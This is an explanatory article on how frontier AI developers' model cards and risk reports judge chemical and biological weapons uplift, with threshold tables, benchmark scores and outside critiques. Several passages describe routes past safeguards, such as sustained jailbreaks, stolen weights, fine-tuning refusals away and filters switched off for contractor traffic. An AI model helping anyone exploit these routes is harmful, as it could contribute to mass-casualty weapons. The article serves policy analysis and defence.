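# AI model cards and their claims about chemical, biological and nuclear weapons risk

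## What is a model card, and what does it say about weapons?

A model card is a document that an AI developer publishes alongside a new model to describe what the model is for, how it was tested and what the tests found. For frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems of their day, the developer also estimates how far the model could help someone make a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapon. The developer then describes its safeguards against misuse: trained refusals, filters on inputs and outputs, checks on who gets access, monitoring, and protection of the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) against theft.

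OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude) and Google DeepMind (Gemini) have all published model cards. In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) compared one from each company, all from spring 2025, chosen partly because they were unusually detailed. Some other companies had released nothing for their flagship models, or too little on chemical and biological testing to analyse. The three still differed in basic ways. For example, Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro's scores with those of earlier Gemini models and gave no scores for human experts, so readers could see that the model had improved but not whether it had reached a worrying level.

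### From model cards to risk reports

The term "model card" comes from *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, a 2019 paper by Margaret Mitchell and colleagues. They proposed that a trained machine-learning model should come with a short, standard record of its intended uses and its performance under different conditions, including for different groups of people. They were concerned with ordinary failure and unfairness, such as an image classifier that works well for one group and badly for another, and their proposal did not cover weapons.

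OpenAI and Anthropic call their documents system cards. The word "system" fits because users interact with a model combined with filters, monitoring and access rules, and a developer may test the model with or without them. Reed and colleagues treat "model card", "system card" and "model report" as names for the same thing, and "card" refers to all of them here.

A current card is a long document, and weapons take up a small part of it. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers attempts to trick the model into misbehaving, the protection of users under 18, the model's conduct when it works unsupervised, and many other topics before biology and chemistry in the tenth section. Cards can also change after release. OpenAI published this one on 3 September 2026 and had logged six changes by the end of the month, including a correction to health scores from a wrongly configured test. It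 therefore helps to cite the version when quoting a figure from a card.

A model card covers one release, so it is poorly suited to assessing how much risk a company's models create together. When Anthropic rewrote its safety framework in February 2026, it committed to separate, periodic risk reports that quantify the risk across all its deployed models (Anthropic, 2026). Developers mostly organize a card test by test. In the August edition of its *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic instead presents its case on misalignment (the danger that a model pursues aims its makers did not intend) as eight numbered claims, followed by a list of ways the argument could fail.

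Both kinds of document are based on a safety framework, a developer's standing policy on which dangerous abilities it tests for and what it will do if a model has them. OpenAI calls its own the Preparedness Framework. Anthropic's is the Responsible Scaling Policy, which first appeared in September 2023 and had gone through eight versions by May 2026. A framework centres on capability thresholds, the levels of ability at which the developer must put stronger safeguards in place. Two of them matter for weapons. A model at the lower threshold could help people with little training to make a known weapon, and a model at the upper threshold could help experts to make a new one. Each developer words these differently, and OpenAI calls them High and Critical.

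The GPT-6 Astra card shows how a developer gets from a framework to a rating. The lower threshold concerns beginners, and OpenAI judged that they are held back by a lack of laboratory skill, especially troubleshooting and tacit knowledge, meaning practical skill that people learn by doing and seldom write down. It gave Astra four tests of these skills and set a pass mark for each based on how human experts perform. Astra passed three, so OpenAI decided to treat it as High. For the upper threshold, OpenAI considered the design of new biological agents one of the main obstacles and ran four tests of biological design. Astra failed all four, so OpenAI did not rate it Critical and kept the safeguards for High.

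Each step in that chain is a judgement. OpenAI presents the bottlenecks as hypotheses. The tests are proxy tasks, which are harmless exercises used in place of dangerous ones because they seem to need similar skill. For three of the four upper-threshold tests, OpenAI writes that setting a mark was difficult, and it relied on internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts. A rating is therefore an expert opinion informed by test scores. Such an opinion is worth having, but readers who mistake it for a measurement will trust it too much.

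"High" describes what the model could do for someone who got past the safeguards. It is not an estimate of the danger to the public with the safeguards on, and it does not block a release. Anthropic's products illustrate the difference. According to its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model. Fable has strong biology and cybersecurity safeguards and is open to everyone, while organisations doing beneficial biomedical or security research can apply for Mythos. Safeguards also restrict honest users. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* explains that the company deliberately launched an earlier version, Fable 5, with almost all biology questions blocked, because dangerous work can look much like ordinary research.

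### Uplift

Developers assess uplift, which is how much more a person can achieve with the model than with what they would otherwise use. They do not look only at whether the model has dangerous knowledge, because libraries contain such knowledge too.

Suppose twenty people who have never repaired a washing machine each get a broken one and an afternoon to fix it. Ten may use only the internet, and the other ten may also use an AI model. If four people succeed with the internet alone and seven succeed with the model, the uplift is three extra repairs for every ten people. Even if the model gave all ten perfect advice, the uplift excludes the roughly four who would have succeeded without it.

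The same reasoning applies to weapons. If a would-be attacker could find a piece of information with a search engine in ten minutes, a model that supplies it has changed very little. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) therefore compares models with the internet, the most easily accessible alternative. The company also gives reasons to expect some uplift even where the facts are public. Information online is contradictory and often misleading, and an assistant, unlike a website, can help someone who gets stuck halfway through an unfamiliar process.

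The uplift a developer measures depends on who is being helped and what the comparison group may use. A model might greatly increase what a beginner can do without helping a specialist at all, which is one reason for having two thresholds. People searching the web in 2026 can also use other AI models, so a developer that lets the comparison group use them will find less uplift from its own model than one that allows only search engines.

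A model can help with one part of making a weapon without enabling someone to make one. Anthropic has run trials in which volunteers drafted a plan for acquiring a biological weapon, some using only the internet and others also using a version of Claude without safeguards. The volunteers with Claude wrote better plans. Anthropic calls such trials imperfect proxies because a real attempt would also require materials, persistence and laboratory skill.

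### Why biology comes first

The abbreviation CBRN covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but most of the testing concerns biology. All ten tests that OpenAI lists under "Biological and Chemical" in the GPT-6 Astra card are about biology. OpenAI explains that it prioritizes biological testing because biological threats are potentially more severe than chemical ones, and it applies the results to the whole category. The chemical part of a "High" rating is therefore largely inferred from biological tests. The card gives no separate rating for radiological or nuclear weapons. Its three rated categories are biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement.

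By July 2025 every safety framework from a frontier developer mentioned biological risk. Anthropic admits that this is not an obvious priority for makers of general-purpose chatbots, but gives two arguments for emphasising it. First, a virus can spread far beyond the people an attacker meant to harm, whereas the effects of most other weapons stay closer to where someone uses them. Second, the materials and equipment needed to make a biological weapon used to be hard to get, which served as an unplanned defence. Cheaper DNA synthesis, standard reagent kits and common laboratory machines may have weakened that defence. If materials are less of an obstacle, a lack of knowledge and skill becomes a greater one, and a language model might supply both.

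The argument about scale is hard to dispute, but the argument about barriers is less certain, and Anthropic says only that biotechnology "may have lowered" some of them. That argument assumes that a lack of know-how is what stops most people, and that written advice can make up for enough of it. Anthropic places the whole subject among risks of low probability and high impact, and says its own staff disagree about how large this one is. The heavy emphasis on biology reflects how bad the worst case would be, rather than a finding that an attack is likely.

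### How the ratings changed

In its August 2024 card for GPT-4o, OpenAI rated the model "low" for biological threats, on a scale that was then low, medium, high and critical. Within a year, both OpenAI and Anthropic had stopped giving such reassurance about their leading models.

Anthropic acted first, switching on stricter protections when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. Its framework called these protections AI Safety Level 3, and they included measures aimed narrowly at CBRN weapons. Anthropic described the step as precautionary, because its models had improved so much on the relevant tests that it could no longer confidently rule out that Opus 4 would give uplift to people with a basic scientific education.

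BGR, a technology news site, reported in June 2025 that OpenAI still placed its reasoning model o3 below the High threshold. On 17 July, OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, a model from the same family that could also browse the web and run code. The *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) states that the company treated the model as High in biology and chemistry and activated the matching safeguards, although it had no "definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. OpenAI used nearly the same words in the card for the reasoning version of GPT-5.

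Neither company had shown that chatbots could now help amateurs build weapons when it made these decisions. In mid-2025, the evidence didn't establish whether the best models had this ability. Both companies changed their default and chose to act as if the models did. That is a sensible way to handle a severe risk, but it means that the 2025 ratings are weaker evidence of what the models can do than the jump from "low" to "High" suggests.

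By late 2026 Anthropic's claim had become firmer. Its decision on Opus 4 had rested on doubt, but in its September card for Claude Mythos 5.1 it judges that the model has reached the lower threshold, CB-1, and could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon. OpenAI's position is less settled than its summary suggests. The company states at the start of the relevant section of the GPT-6 Astra card that the model "reaches" the High level. Further down, it again describes the rating as a precaution and says that two of the three tests behind it may be saturated (models score so high that the test no longer tells them apart) and that further laboratory trials might change the conclusion.

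Both companies say their models remain below the upper threshold. Anthropic judges, "with some uncertainty", that Mythos 5.1 cannot yet substitute for the experts whose scarcity limits the development of new weapons. On its transparency site, Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 5.5 is also below the upper threshold for chemical and biological weapons.

A statement that a model is "below the upper threshold" means something different in 2026 than it did in 2025, because companies have changed the threshold or how they test for it. When Anthropic added a higher CBRN threshold in March 2025, it defined it by the help a model could give to a moderately resourced state programme. It revised its threshold for new chemical and biological weapons in May 2026, and the September card's assessment depends on whether the model could replace scarce expertise. OpenAI kept its Critical level but replaced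 two of its three tests for that level with three new ones, partly because it had found flaws in the two it dropped.

OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on 17 November, covers the company's newest models and includes separate sets of biology tests for the High and Critical thresholds. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary on the card, quotes OpenAI's determination that both models meet the High threshold in biology and chemistry. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies catastrophic biological risks, tested GPT-6.2 Astra before release. Its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes gains on some measures and losses on others, with no distinct step up in biological ability. Mowshowitz doubts that the models deserve a Critical rating in biology, but is "not so confident that they don't".

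## How do labs argue that the risk is low?

Developers use three arguments to defend the release of a model. They can argue that the model cannot help much with a weapon (inability), that it may be able to help but safeguards keep misusers from getting that help (safeguards), or that similar help is already available elsewhere, so one more model changes little (marginal risk). Developers often combine these arguments in one card. For example, a company might rely on safeguards for known weapons and on inability for new ones.

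Readers need to know which argument a card relies on, because each can fail while the others hold. A harder test can undermine the claim that a model can't help build these weapons but leave its safeguards unaffected. If someone switches off a filter, it no longer protects anyone, regardless of what the tests found.

### What the thresholds say

A claim that a model is unable to help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons needs a standard that specifies what the model can't do and for whom. The capability thresholds in a company's safety framework set that standard. The table compares Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) with OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework and Meta's Frontier AI Framework. Companies revise these documents often, so each row gives the version's date.

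| Developer and version | Lower threshold | Upper threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | The model can "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" to make or obtain, and use, chemical or biological weapons "with serious potential for catastrophic damages" | The model can "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" that is "currently the primary barrier" to developing new weapons "with potential for catastrophic harm" |
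| OpenAI, April 2025 | High: the model gives "meaningful counterfactual assistance" to "novice" actors "that enables them to create known biological or chemical threats" | Critical: the model can enable an expert to "develop a highly dangerous novel threat vector", or can carry out the whole process with connected equipment "without human intervention" |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | In the company's reference scenarios, the model helps attackers with few or moderate resources enough to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale" | No separate threshold for new weapons |
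| Meta, February 2025 | High: the model gives "significant uplift towards execution of a threat scenario" but does not enable the whole scenario | Critical: the model would "uniquely enable" a scenario that could end in catastrophe, and Meta cannot reduce that risk for the planned release |

Meta's two levels fit the columns only loosely because they differ in how much the model contributes to an attack, whereas Anthropic and OpenAI distinguish helping beginners with known weapons from helping experts with new ones. Google DeepMind's threshold refers to expected harm, so judging whether a model has reached it requires considering how likely an attack is as well as what the model can do. A model could therefore reach one company's threshold but not another's, even if the companies agreed on the facts.

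The beginners in these definitions have some training. Anthropic gives the example of someone with an undergraduate science degree, and OpenAI's "novice" is anyone with a basic relevant technical background. Anthropic's footnotes also describe a more capable group, a team with millions of dollars and support from recent PhDs of leading programmes. To meet that definition, the model would have to substitute for one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists.

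Labs measure a model's added risk against different baselines. OpenAI compares the model's assistance with that of the tools available in 2021, and Anthropic's upper threshold gives the example of a world with only the best AI models of 2023. With a fixed baseline, a model cannot fall below the threshold merely because rival models have improved. Meta's threshold covers only what a model "uniquely" enables, so a model can fall below it if another model already enables the same thing.

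### Inability

The inability argument has three premises. Making the weapon requires certain abilities, tests would reveal those abilities in a model that had them, and this model's tests did not reveal them. Anthropic's February 2026 verdict on new weapons rested almost entirely on this argument, because the company's filters did not yet cover all the work involved in making one.

To know which abilities matter, a developer needs a threat model, an account of who might attack, how, and where they would get stuck. In its February Risk Report, Anthropic admitted that it had not yet worked out in detail which kinds of help would matter most for new weapons, and that its tests gave only general indications of risk. This is a serious gap, because a model might pass every test and still help at a step that nobody thought to test. The gap is smaller for known weapons, since past programmes and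 attacks give some idea of what stops people.

Tests can also miss an ability, often because of weak elicitation, which means that testers do not get the best out of the model. An outside review on the forum LessWrong, *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, gives a possible example. In one biological design task, human participants had two to three hours, while the model had two hours of tool use and one million tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes), worth about $50. The reviewers valued the humans' time at roughly $150 to $250 an hour and estimated that the humans had two to ten times the model's resources. Models often do better on hard problems with larger budgets, so the score may understate what Mythos 5.1 could do for a well-funded team.

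Anthropic had a further reason for caution in February. It had removed some of the training data for Claude Opus 4.6, its most capable model at the time, to make the model weaker in dangerous areas. The company thought it plausible that a sophisticated attacker who obtained the weights could undo this with further training. Because the tests measured the model as Anthropic had built it, they might understate how capable a stolen copy could become in those areas.

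A failed test is evidence that a model lacks a dangerous ability only if a model with that ability would have passed. The proxy task must therefore be no harder than the real work. As models improve, this argument can easily fail. Once a model passes, the developer can no longer rule the ability out, but it has not shown that the model has it, because the real work may be much harder than the proxy. Anthropic reached this point for known weapons with Opus 4.

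It is now close to the same point for new weapons. By February, Opus 4.6 had beaten human baselines on several biology tests, and the verdict depended heavily on specialists who had worked with the model. They found it fast and wide-ranging but poor at producing original ideas and at telling valuable ideas from implausible ones. Anthropic's card for the later and stronger Claude Mythos 5 again places the model below the upper threshold, but calls this "a much less clear and obvious judgment than with previous models". The company says Mythos 5 is weak at open-ended ideation and at recovering from critical errors, but thinks it may now be able to replace world-class experts in a few areas.

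The LessWrong reviewers agree that Mythos 5.1 probably falls short of the upper threshold, but they are less comfortable with the basis for that verdict. It may involve fewer than ten experts, only three of whom gave feedback on chemical weapons, so one or two different opinions could change it. The argument that the model is unable to help develop new weapons is still credible, but it increasingly depends on weaknesses of judgement that are hard to measure and that a later model might not have.

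### Is information what attackers lack?

Some researchers think the danger is lower than the labs suggest. In *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*, Peppin, Reuel, Casper and colleagues (2024) reviewed the published research on whether AI raises the risk of biological attacks. They doubted that access to information is the main obstacle, because much of the information is already public and an attacker would still need materials, equipment and laboratory skill. They found the existing studies immature, often speculative and limited in method, and concluded that the models of the time did not pose an immediate risk.

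If Peppin and colleagues are right, a developer could concede that its model knows a great deal and still argue that it adds little danger. Anthropic and OpenAI instead argue that a model can also help a person who is stuck. By testing for troubleshooting and tacit knowledge, OpenAI accepted much of Peppin and colleagues' account of the obstacles, but treated those obstacles as ones a model might help overcome. Anthropic is more tentative. It lists experts' disagreement about how much tacit knowledge matters among the reasons it cannot say how much its best models would help a real attacker.

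Brent and McKelvey (2025) argue in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, published by the research organisation RAND, that safety assessments may create a false sense of security when they count on tacit knowledge as a barrier and use inadequate benchmarks. One of their cases is a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to make an explosive. The case is a fair reason not to assume that practical difficulty will stop everybody, but it is a single case from chemistry, and work with living organisms may go wrong in other ways.

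Peppin and colleagues' criticism of the research is less dated than their conclusion about the models, which concerned systems about two years older than those of late 2026. A newer model can fill gaps that an older one could not, but it still can't supply materials. How far good advice makes up for a lack of practice is an empirical question that neither a review of earlier studies nor a historical case can settle.

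### Precautionary ratings

A developer that can no longer show that its model is unable to help with such weapons may give it a precautionary rating, as Anthropic and OpenAI did in 2025. In February Anthropic wrote that its models with stronger protections "potentially do meet" the lower threshold, and that it was highly uncertain. A few months later, it likewise found it difficult to say with full confidence whether Mythos 5 had crossed the threshold, and applied the protections anyway.

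Such caution also gives the developer less reason to find out whether a model has crossed a threshold. Anthropic explains that when its safeguards are enough to keep risk low, it may go into less detail on this question, because the answer matters less to its overall assessment.

In the table on known weapons in Anthropic's February Risk Report, the uplift trial and expert review listed under Opus 4.6 are results for the older Opus 4. Anthropic did not repeat either one for the newer model. It reserves expensive trials for models behind the frontier, where the result could decide which level of protection a model needs. That is a reasonable way to spend a testing budget, but it leaves the public with old evidence about how much the strongest models would help a beginner.

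### Safeguards

After giving a model a precautionary rating, a lab argues that the risk is low because, although the model might help attackers, the safeguards keep them from getting that help. Anthropic's February version of this argument for known weapons has three main premises: an attacker would need the model's help for a long time, the filters make such help very hard to obtain, and the ways around the filters are hard to use.

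Anthropic's confidence in its safeguards depends partly on attackers needing help over a long period. The company expects a biological weapon to take months to make and a non-expert to need dozens of answers along the way. An attacker would then need a jailbreak (a method of getting a model to answer what it should refuse) that works on one question after another without making the answers worse, and Anthropic considers such jailbreaks rare. If a single conversation were enough, a brief or partial failure of the filters could be dangerous, and Anthropic says it has less confidence in its safeguards in that case.

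In *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), a review of the August edition, Zvi Mowshowitz challenges the assumption that an attacker would need help many times. He argues that an attacker may have only one problem left to solve, and that one exchange could solve it. Both views can be right about different people. A beginner is likely to get stuck repeatedly, while a trained biologist may need help only once or twice. The safeguards argument is therefore more convincing for the lower threshold, which concerns people with little training, than for the upper one.

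An attacker could also avoid the filters, for example by abusing the account of an approved customer who is exempt from them or by stealing the model's weights. In February, Anthropic judged these routes unlikely, but it expected to grant more exemptions over time, and its claim about theft covered most attackers, not states. In the Mythos 5 card, Anthropic writes more bluntly that a well-resourced state making a determined attempt "could have a significant chance" of reaching the model's biological abilities without safeguards. The company did not believe that such states were prioritising this, but that belief concerns their intentions and gives no assurance about Anthropic's defences.

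As of February, Anthropic had not extended its filters to everything that might help a team design a new weapon, because doing so could hold back useful life sciences research. It was unsure whether any set of safeguards could make that risk very low without drawbacks that society should not accept.

### Marginal risk

Publishing a model's weights makes it much harder to argue that safeguards keep the risk low. Anyone can download the model, run it without the company's filters and train its refusals away, and the company cannot withdraw copies that people have already downloaded. Developers of open-weight models therefore tend to argue that their model adds little to what people can already download.

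OpenAI made two arguments for low risk when it released gpt-oss, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2, in August 2025. It fine-tuned the larger model for biology, as a capable attacker might, and concluded that even this version stayed below its High threshold. It also found that other open models already came close to the fine-tuned version on most of its biology tests. In its report on Code World Model, a programming model it released openly the following month, Meta similarly found no additional frontier risks "beyond those present in the current AI ecosystem".

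The argument holds only if attackers can already get comparable help, the new model is not much better, and a small improvement in ability means a small increase in danger.

The claim about availability depends on which models the lab compares. A closed model of equal ability is a poor baseline for an open one, because the closed model has filters and its owner can ban users. OpenAI compared its open model with other open models, which was the right choice in this respect. Ability is harder to compare. Two models with the same score on a saturated test may perform very differently on a long project, so a lab may find its model "no better than existing models" only because the tests could not measure the difference. The premise about consequences is the least certain, since a slightly better model might solve the one problem that was stopping somebody from making a weapon.

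Even where all three premises hold for a single release, they can mislead when many companies use them in turn, because every release raises the baseline for the next. If ten developers in turn each publish a model that raises the chance of an attack by 5% over its level just before the release, each can truthfully call its addition small, but together they raise the chance by 63%. When Meta released Code World Model, gpt-oss was already part of the ecosystem against which a developer could measure a new model.

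The usual reply is that a developer controls only its own decision. If an attacker can already download an equally good model, withholding another one prevents nothing and deprives honest users of its benefits. In its scaling policy, Anthropic makes a related argument about pausing: if a careful company stops while others carry on, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the careful company can no longer do safety research.

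The reply works for one company facing one decision, provided the equivalent model really exists. It does not answer the objection about the series as a whole, because every company in the series can make the same reply. It is also convenient for the company making it. Anthropic's earlier policy implied that the company would pause if it could not keep risks acceptable, but a footnote allowed it to relax its safeguards if a competitor was reaching the same thresholds without equivalent safeguards. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund of GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, argue that using this footnote would have given Anthropic a reason to claim that its marginal contribution was small even when it was not. They were uneasy when Anthropic dropped the implied promise to pause in February 2026, but on balance preferred an open change to a promise the company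 would not keep.

The rewritten policy partly protects against this problem. If Anthropic finds that the absolute risk from models like its own is high, and goes ahead partly because its marginal contribution is low, it must publish a comparison with its competitors and explain how the comparison affected its decision. It must also describe the benefits of continuing and what it did to alert the public and encourage regulation. If the marginal argument plays a major part, the Risk Report needs approval from the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company. These rules do not prevent a gradual rise in risk, but they make it harder for the company to overlook or conceal one.

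### Anthropic's ratings in February 2026

Anthropic's first full Risk Report combines the arguments into overall ratings. It rates the risk from known chemical and biological weapons "very low but not negligible". It rates the risk from new ones "low", with substantial uncertainty.

For known weapons, Anthropic argued that its older and smaller models, such as Claude Sonnet 4, were not capable enough to contribute much to catastrophic risk, even if attackers had full access to them. For Opus 4.6 and other strong models, it argued that safeguards kept the risk low. The risk estimate is also lower because past chemical and biological attacks by terrorists have been rare and have caused limited casualties. Anthropic still thought that even a modest increase in the risk deserved high priority because a pandemic can do so much damage.

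Anthropic based its rating for new weapons on the model's inability to help and on the low probability of a chain of events. A well-resourced group would have to try to design an unprecedentedly dangerous weapon, succeed, and then use it or let it escape. Anthropic considered each step plausible but the whole sequence highly unlikely. Mowshowitz distrusts this reasoning, which Anthropic repeated in August, because the chain has only three steps and, as he reads Anthropic, the company believes the first is probably already happening. The objection has some force, since the February report cites credible evidence of secret weapons programmes. But those programmes may not be trying to design something worse than any known weapon, so the evidence does not establish the first step.

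Anthropic probably gave the danger from new weapons the higher rating because a new weapon could do more damage, the company had less faith in its tests for this danger, and its filters did not yet fully cover it.

Anthropic then made a stronger claim than it needed to, stating that its ratings for known and new weapons each held for both marginal and absolute risk. It used "marginal risk" to mean the risk that its models add to the risk from other developers' systems, and "absolute risk" to mean the risk that the whole industry would pose if every developer had models and practices like Anthropic's. If the absolute risk is very low, Anthropic's own share must be too, so the company was not relying on worse models existing elsewhere.

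This is a better standard than marginal risk alone, because a company that reports only marginal risk looks safer whenever a rival releases something dangerous. But Anthropic's "absolute" figure is for a hypothetical industry in which every developer has Anthropic's safeguards. In reality, some developers have weaker protections and some release models that anyone can download, so readers cannot take "very low" as Anthropic's estimate of the danger the world faces from AI-assisted weapons.

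Neither rating covers how Anthropic may speed up other developers. Those developers can train on its models' outputs against its rules, learn from its research, or attract investment because it has shown that the business makes money. They might then build equally capable models without equal safeguards. Anthropic called these effects "meaningful caveats" to its conclusions about low risk and said it could not easily measure them. For a frontier company, they could outweigh the direct risk from its own products, so they deserve more attention than their place near the end of the document suggests.

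In August, Anthropic raised its February risk rating for known weapons from "very low" to "low" after discovering that its filters had not covered traffic from outside contractors, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026). The models had not changed, but one of the premises about safeguards had been false when Anthropic published the rating, and neither the company nor its readers knew that at the time.

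### From "significantly help" to "functionally substitute"

In February Anthropic's upper threshold covered AI that could "significantly help threat actors", such as moderately resourced teams with expert support, to make and use new weapons. Anthropic changed the wording on 26 May 2026, and the threshold now covers AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. To reach it, a model would have to enable a well-resourced team to do the whole job, from design to use, that would otherwise require a world-leading specialist.

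Anthropic said it had revised the threshold "to better track the threat model of concern". In its card for Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic describes the change as a clarification rather than a substantive revision, according to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, an entry on a site that tracks companies' documents.

The next models make that description hard to accept. Anthropic writes that Mythos 5 can probably accelerate well-resourced expert teams at developing new biological weapons and "materially increase their chances of success". That is significant help in the ordinary sense, so Mythos 5 would plausibly have crossed the old threshold. It does not cross the new one because it cannot replace most kinds of world-class expertise. According to The Next Web, the August Risk Report likewise states that Anthropic's models may provide significant uplift to the relevant actors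 but do not meet the reworded threshold.

There is a case for the change, because "significantly help" is vague and almost any good research assistant helps an expert team to some extent. If every strong scientific model crossed the threshold, it would no longer identify the especially dangerous ones. The new wording depends on whether the model removes a particular obstacle, the shortage of top specialists. Although this requires more help from the model, the new threshold also covers less destructive weapons. The February wording covered only weapons that could do damage "far beyond" that of past catastrophes such as COVID-19, whereas Anthropic's current policy includes weapons whose consequences could be comparable to those of COVID-19.

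Mowshowitz accepts the replacement of experts as a reasonable main scenario but worries about considering only that one. A model might make a weapons programme much more dangerous by speeding up the programme's existing experts, and the new threshold leaves that out. Mowshowitz also has a broader complaint. Thresholds were meant to be advance promises that a company would take a certain step if a model could do a certain thing. Mowshowitz now expects a frontier lab to change a threshold, or find some other way round it, when a model crosses it in a way that seems harmless, and to act as if a model had crossed it when the model is obviously risky but technically below it.

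Anthropic's handling of Mythos 5 fits the second half of that prediction. The company formally kept the model below the upper threshold, but despite the rewording it released the public version, Fable 5, with new restrictions on advanced biology.

The change in wording did affect the standard of proof. For models above the upper threshold, Anthropic recommends that developers make a strong argument that even well-resourced attackers are unlikely to get past the safeguards or cause a catastrophe with stolen weights. The recommendation is for the whole industry, and Anthropic does not commit to following it alone. Anthropic had already conceded that a determined state might well gain access to Mythos 5's biological abilities. If the old wording had still applied and Mythos 5 had crossed the threshold, Anthropic would have had to explain publicly why it was releasing a model that probably fell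 short of its own recommended standard.

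## What do benchmark scores show?

Companies need evidence about whether a model crosses their risk thresholds, and most of the published evidence comes from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with known answers. Benchmarks cost little to run, companies can repeat them on every new model, and readers can compare the scores with those of human experts. But people easily read too much into the scores, because answering questions about laboratory work is very different from doing it.

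GPT-6 Astra is a good case to study because OpenAI published the size, pass mark and result of each biology test behind its verdict. OpenAI calls a pass mark an "indicative threshold", which is easy to confuse with the capability threshold that the test helps to assess.

### Tests for the lower threshold

All four lower-threshold tests concern troubleshooting, which means working out why an experiment failed and how to fix it. The last column of the table counts each refusal by Astra as a correct answer.

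| Test | Questions | Human comparison | Pass mark | Astra's score | Score with refusals counted as correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 322, multiple choice | 36 virologists, averaging 22.1% | 31% | 55.78% | 63.11% |
| ProtocolQA | 108, short answer | 19 PhD scientists | 54% | 41.36% | 45.37% |
| Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting | 60, multiple choice | Experts' most common answers | 80% | 63.33% | 90.00% |
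| TroubleshootingBench | 156, short answer | 12 PhD scientists | 36.4% | 48.44% | 63.46% |

The virology questions come from SecureBio. PhD-level virologists wrote them and reviewed one another's work. Each question describes a situation in a laboratory, sometimes with a picture, and lists four to ten statements. A model gets credit only if it picks every true statement and no false one. Random guessing would succeed about once in 16 tries on a question with four statements, and about once in 1,000 on a question with ten. This strict marking helps to explain why virologists averaged only 22.1%.

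FutureHouse, a nonprofit that builds AI tools for science, wrote the original ProtocolQA as a multiple-choice test. OpenAI removed the choices so that a model must write a short answer, which makes the test harder and more realistic. Each question puts a glaring error into a common published procedure, describes the result of following the flawed procedure, and asks how to fix it.

OpenAI built the tacit knowledge test with Gryphon Scientific, a biosecurity consultancy. OpenAI divides the making of a biological threat into five stages, and the questions cover all of them. The writers wanted questions that an outsider could answer only by finding the right researchers, or that only people who had tried the procedure would get right. The questions are unpublished, so the answers are unlikely to be in a model's training data.

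For TroubleshootingBench, scientists wrote out 52 procedures they had used in their own laboratories. If a procedure came from a publication, they had to change several steps. They then wrote three questions per procedure, each describing a realistic mistake and the failure it caused.

In three of the tests, the pass mark is the 80th-percentile expert score, which is better than the scores of about four in five of the experts tested. (For virology, OpenAI had the 78th-percentile score, 30.8%, and rounded it up.) The pass mark for the tacit knowledge test is 80%, a "consensus" figure that OpenAI derived from the experts' most common answer to each question. The comparison groups are small. TroubleshootingBench's had 12 people, so the 80th percentile is roughly the third-best score, and one or two different recruits could have moved the pass mark noticeably. SecureBio also notes that the human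 experts in its assessments often answer only some of a test's questions.

Astra is far above the virology mark and clearly above the TroubleshootingBench mark, whether or not refusals count as correct. It misses the ProtocolQA mark either way, by about nine questions out of 108 on the more generous count. This is odd because a model that learned from published text should do better on ProtocolQA's well-known published procedures than on TroubleshootingBench's private ones, as the human experts apparently did, but Astra did worse. The two tests are nominally of the same skill but seem to measure partly different things, and neither is a reliable guide on its own.

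### How refusals can decide a verdict

Astra passes the tacit knowledge test only if its refusals count as correct answers. It answered 38 of 60 questions correctly (63.33%), below the pass mark of 80%, or 48 questions. OpenAI then also counted as correct the 16 questions that Astra had refused or had answered only in a cautious, incomplete way, which raised the total to 54, or 90%.

Neither count shows what Astra would have scored if it had answered everything. If it had guessed at random among the four choices on the 16 questions it refused, it would have got about four right, for a total of 42 (70%), and failed. It needed ten of the 16 to pass. If it had done as well on them as on the questions it answered, where it was right about 86% of the time, it would have got around 14 and passed. The refused questions may be harder than the rest, since a model is most likely to refuse the ones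 closest to weapons work, but they would have to be much harder for Astra to fail. OpenAI's verdict on this test is therefore probably right, although it depends on questions that Astra didn't answer.

OpenAI counts refusals as successes to get a cautious upper estimate, so a model that refused every question would score 100%. This makes sense when a company is deciding whether to apply safeguards, because any error overstates the model's ability, but it makes comparisons over time unreliable. Astra refused notably more often than earlier models on some of these tests, and OpenAI attributes most of the large jump in some scores to Astra's safety training, not to greater ability.

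SecureBio excludes refused questions and reports accuracy on the rest. Astra scored 57.8% on the virology test by that method, compared with OpenAI's adjusted figure of 63.11%. Readers who compare scores from different organisations need to check which correction each one used, because a gap between scores may come from the corrections rather than the models.

The same problem affects OpenAI's newest results. Mowshowitz reports that the GPT-6.2 models did slightly worse than GPT-6 Astra on the lower-threshold tests and made small net progress on the upper ones. The slight fall could mean that the new models are weaker at troubleshooting, or that they refused fewer questions and so received fewer marks for refusals. SecureBio, which excludes refusals, found that GPT-6.2 Astra scored about three percentage points higher than GPT-6 Astra on the virology test.

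A developer can avoid much of this guesswork by testing a helpful-only model, which has had no refusal training. OpenAI did this for the biological design tests it used for the upper threshold, where it had trained the public model to refuse many requests.

### Tests for the upper threshold

OpenAI lists both creative ideas and design among the bottlenecks for experts, but all four of its upper-threshold tests are about design. Each requires a model to predict the results of real biological experiments.

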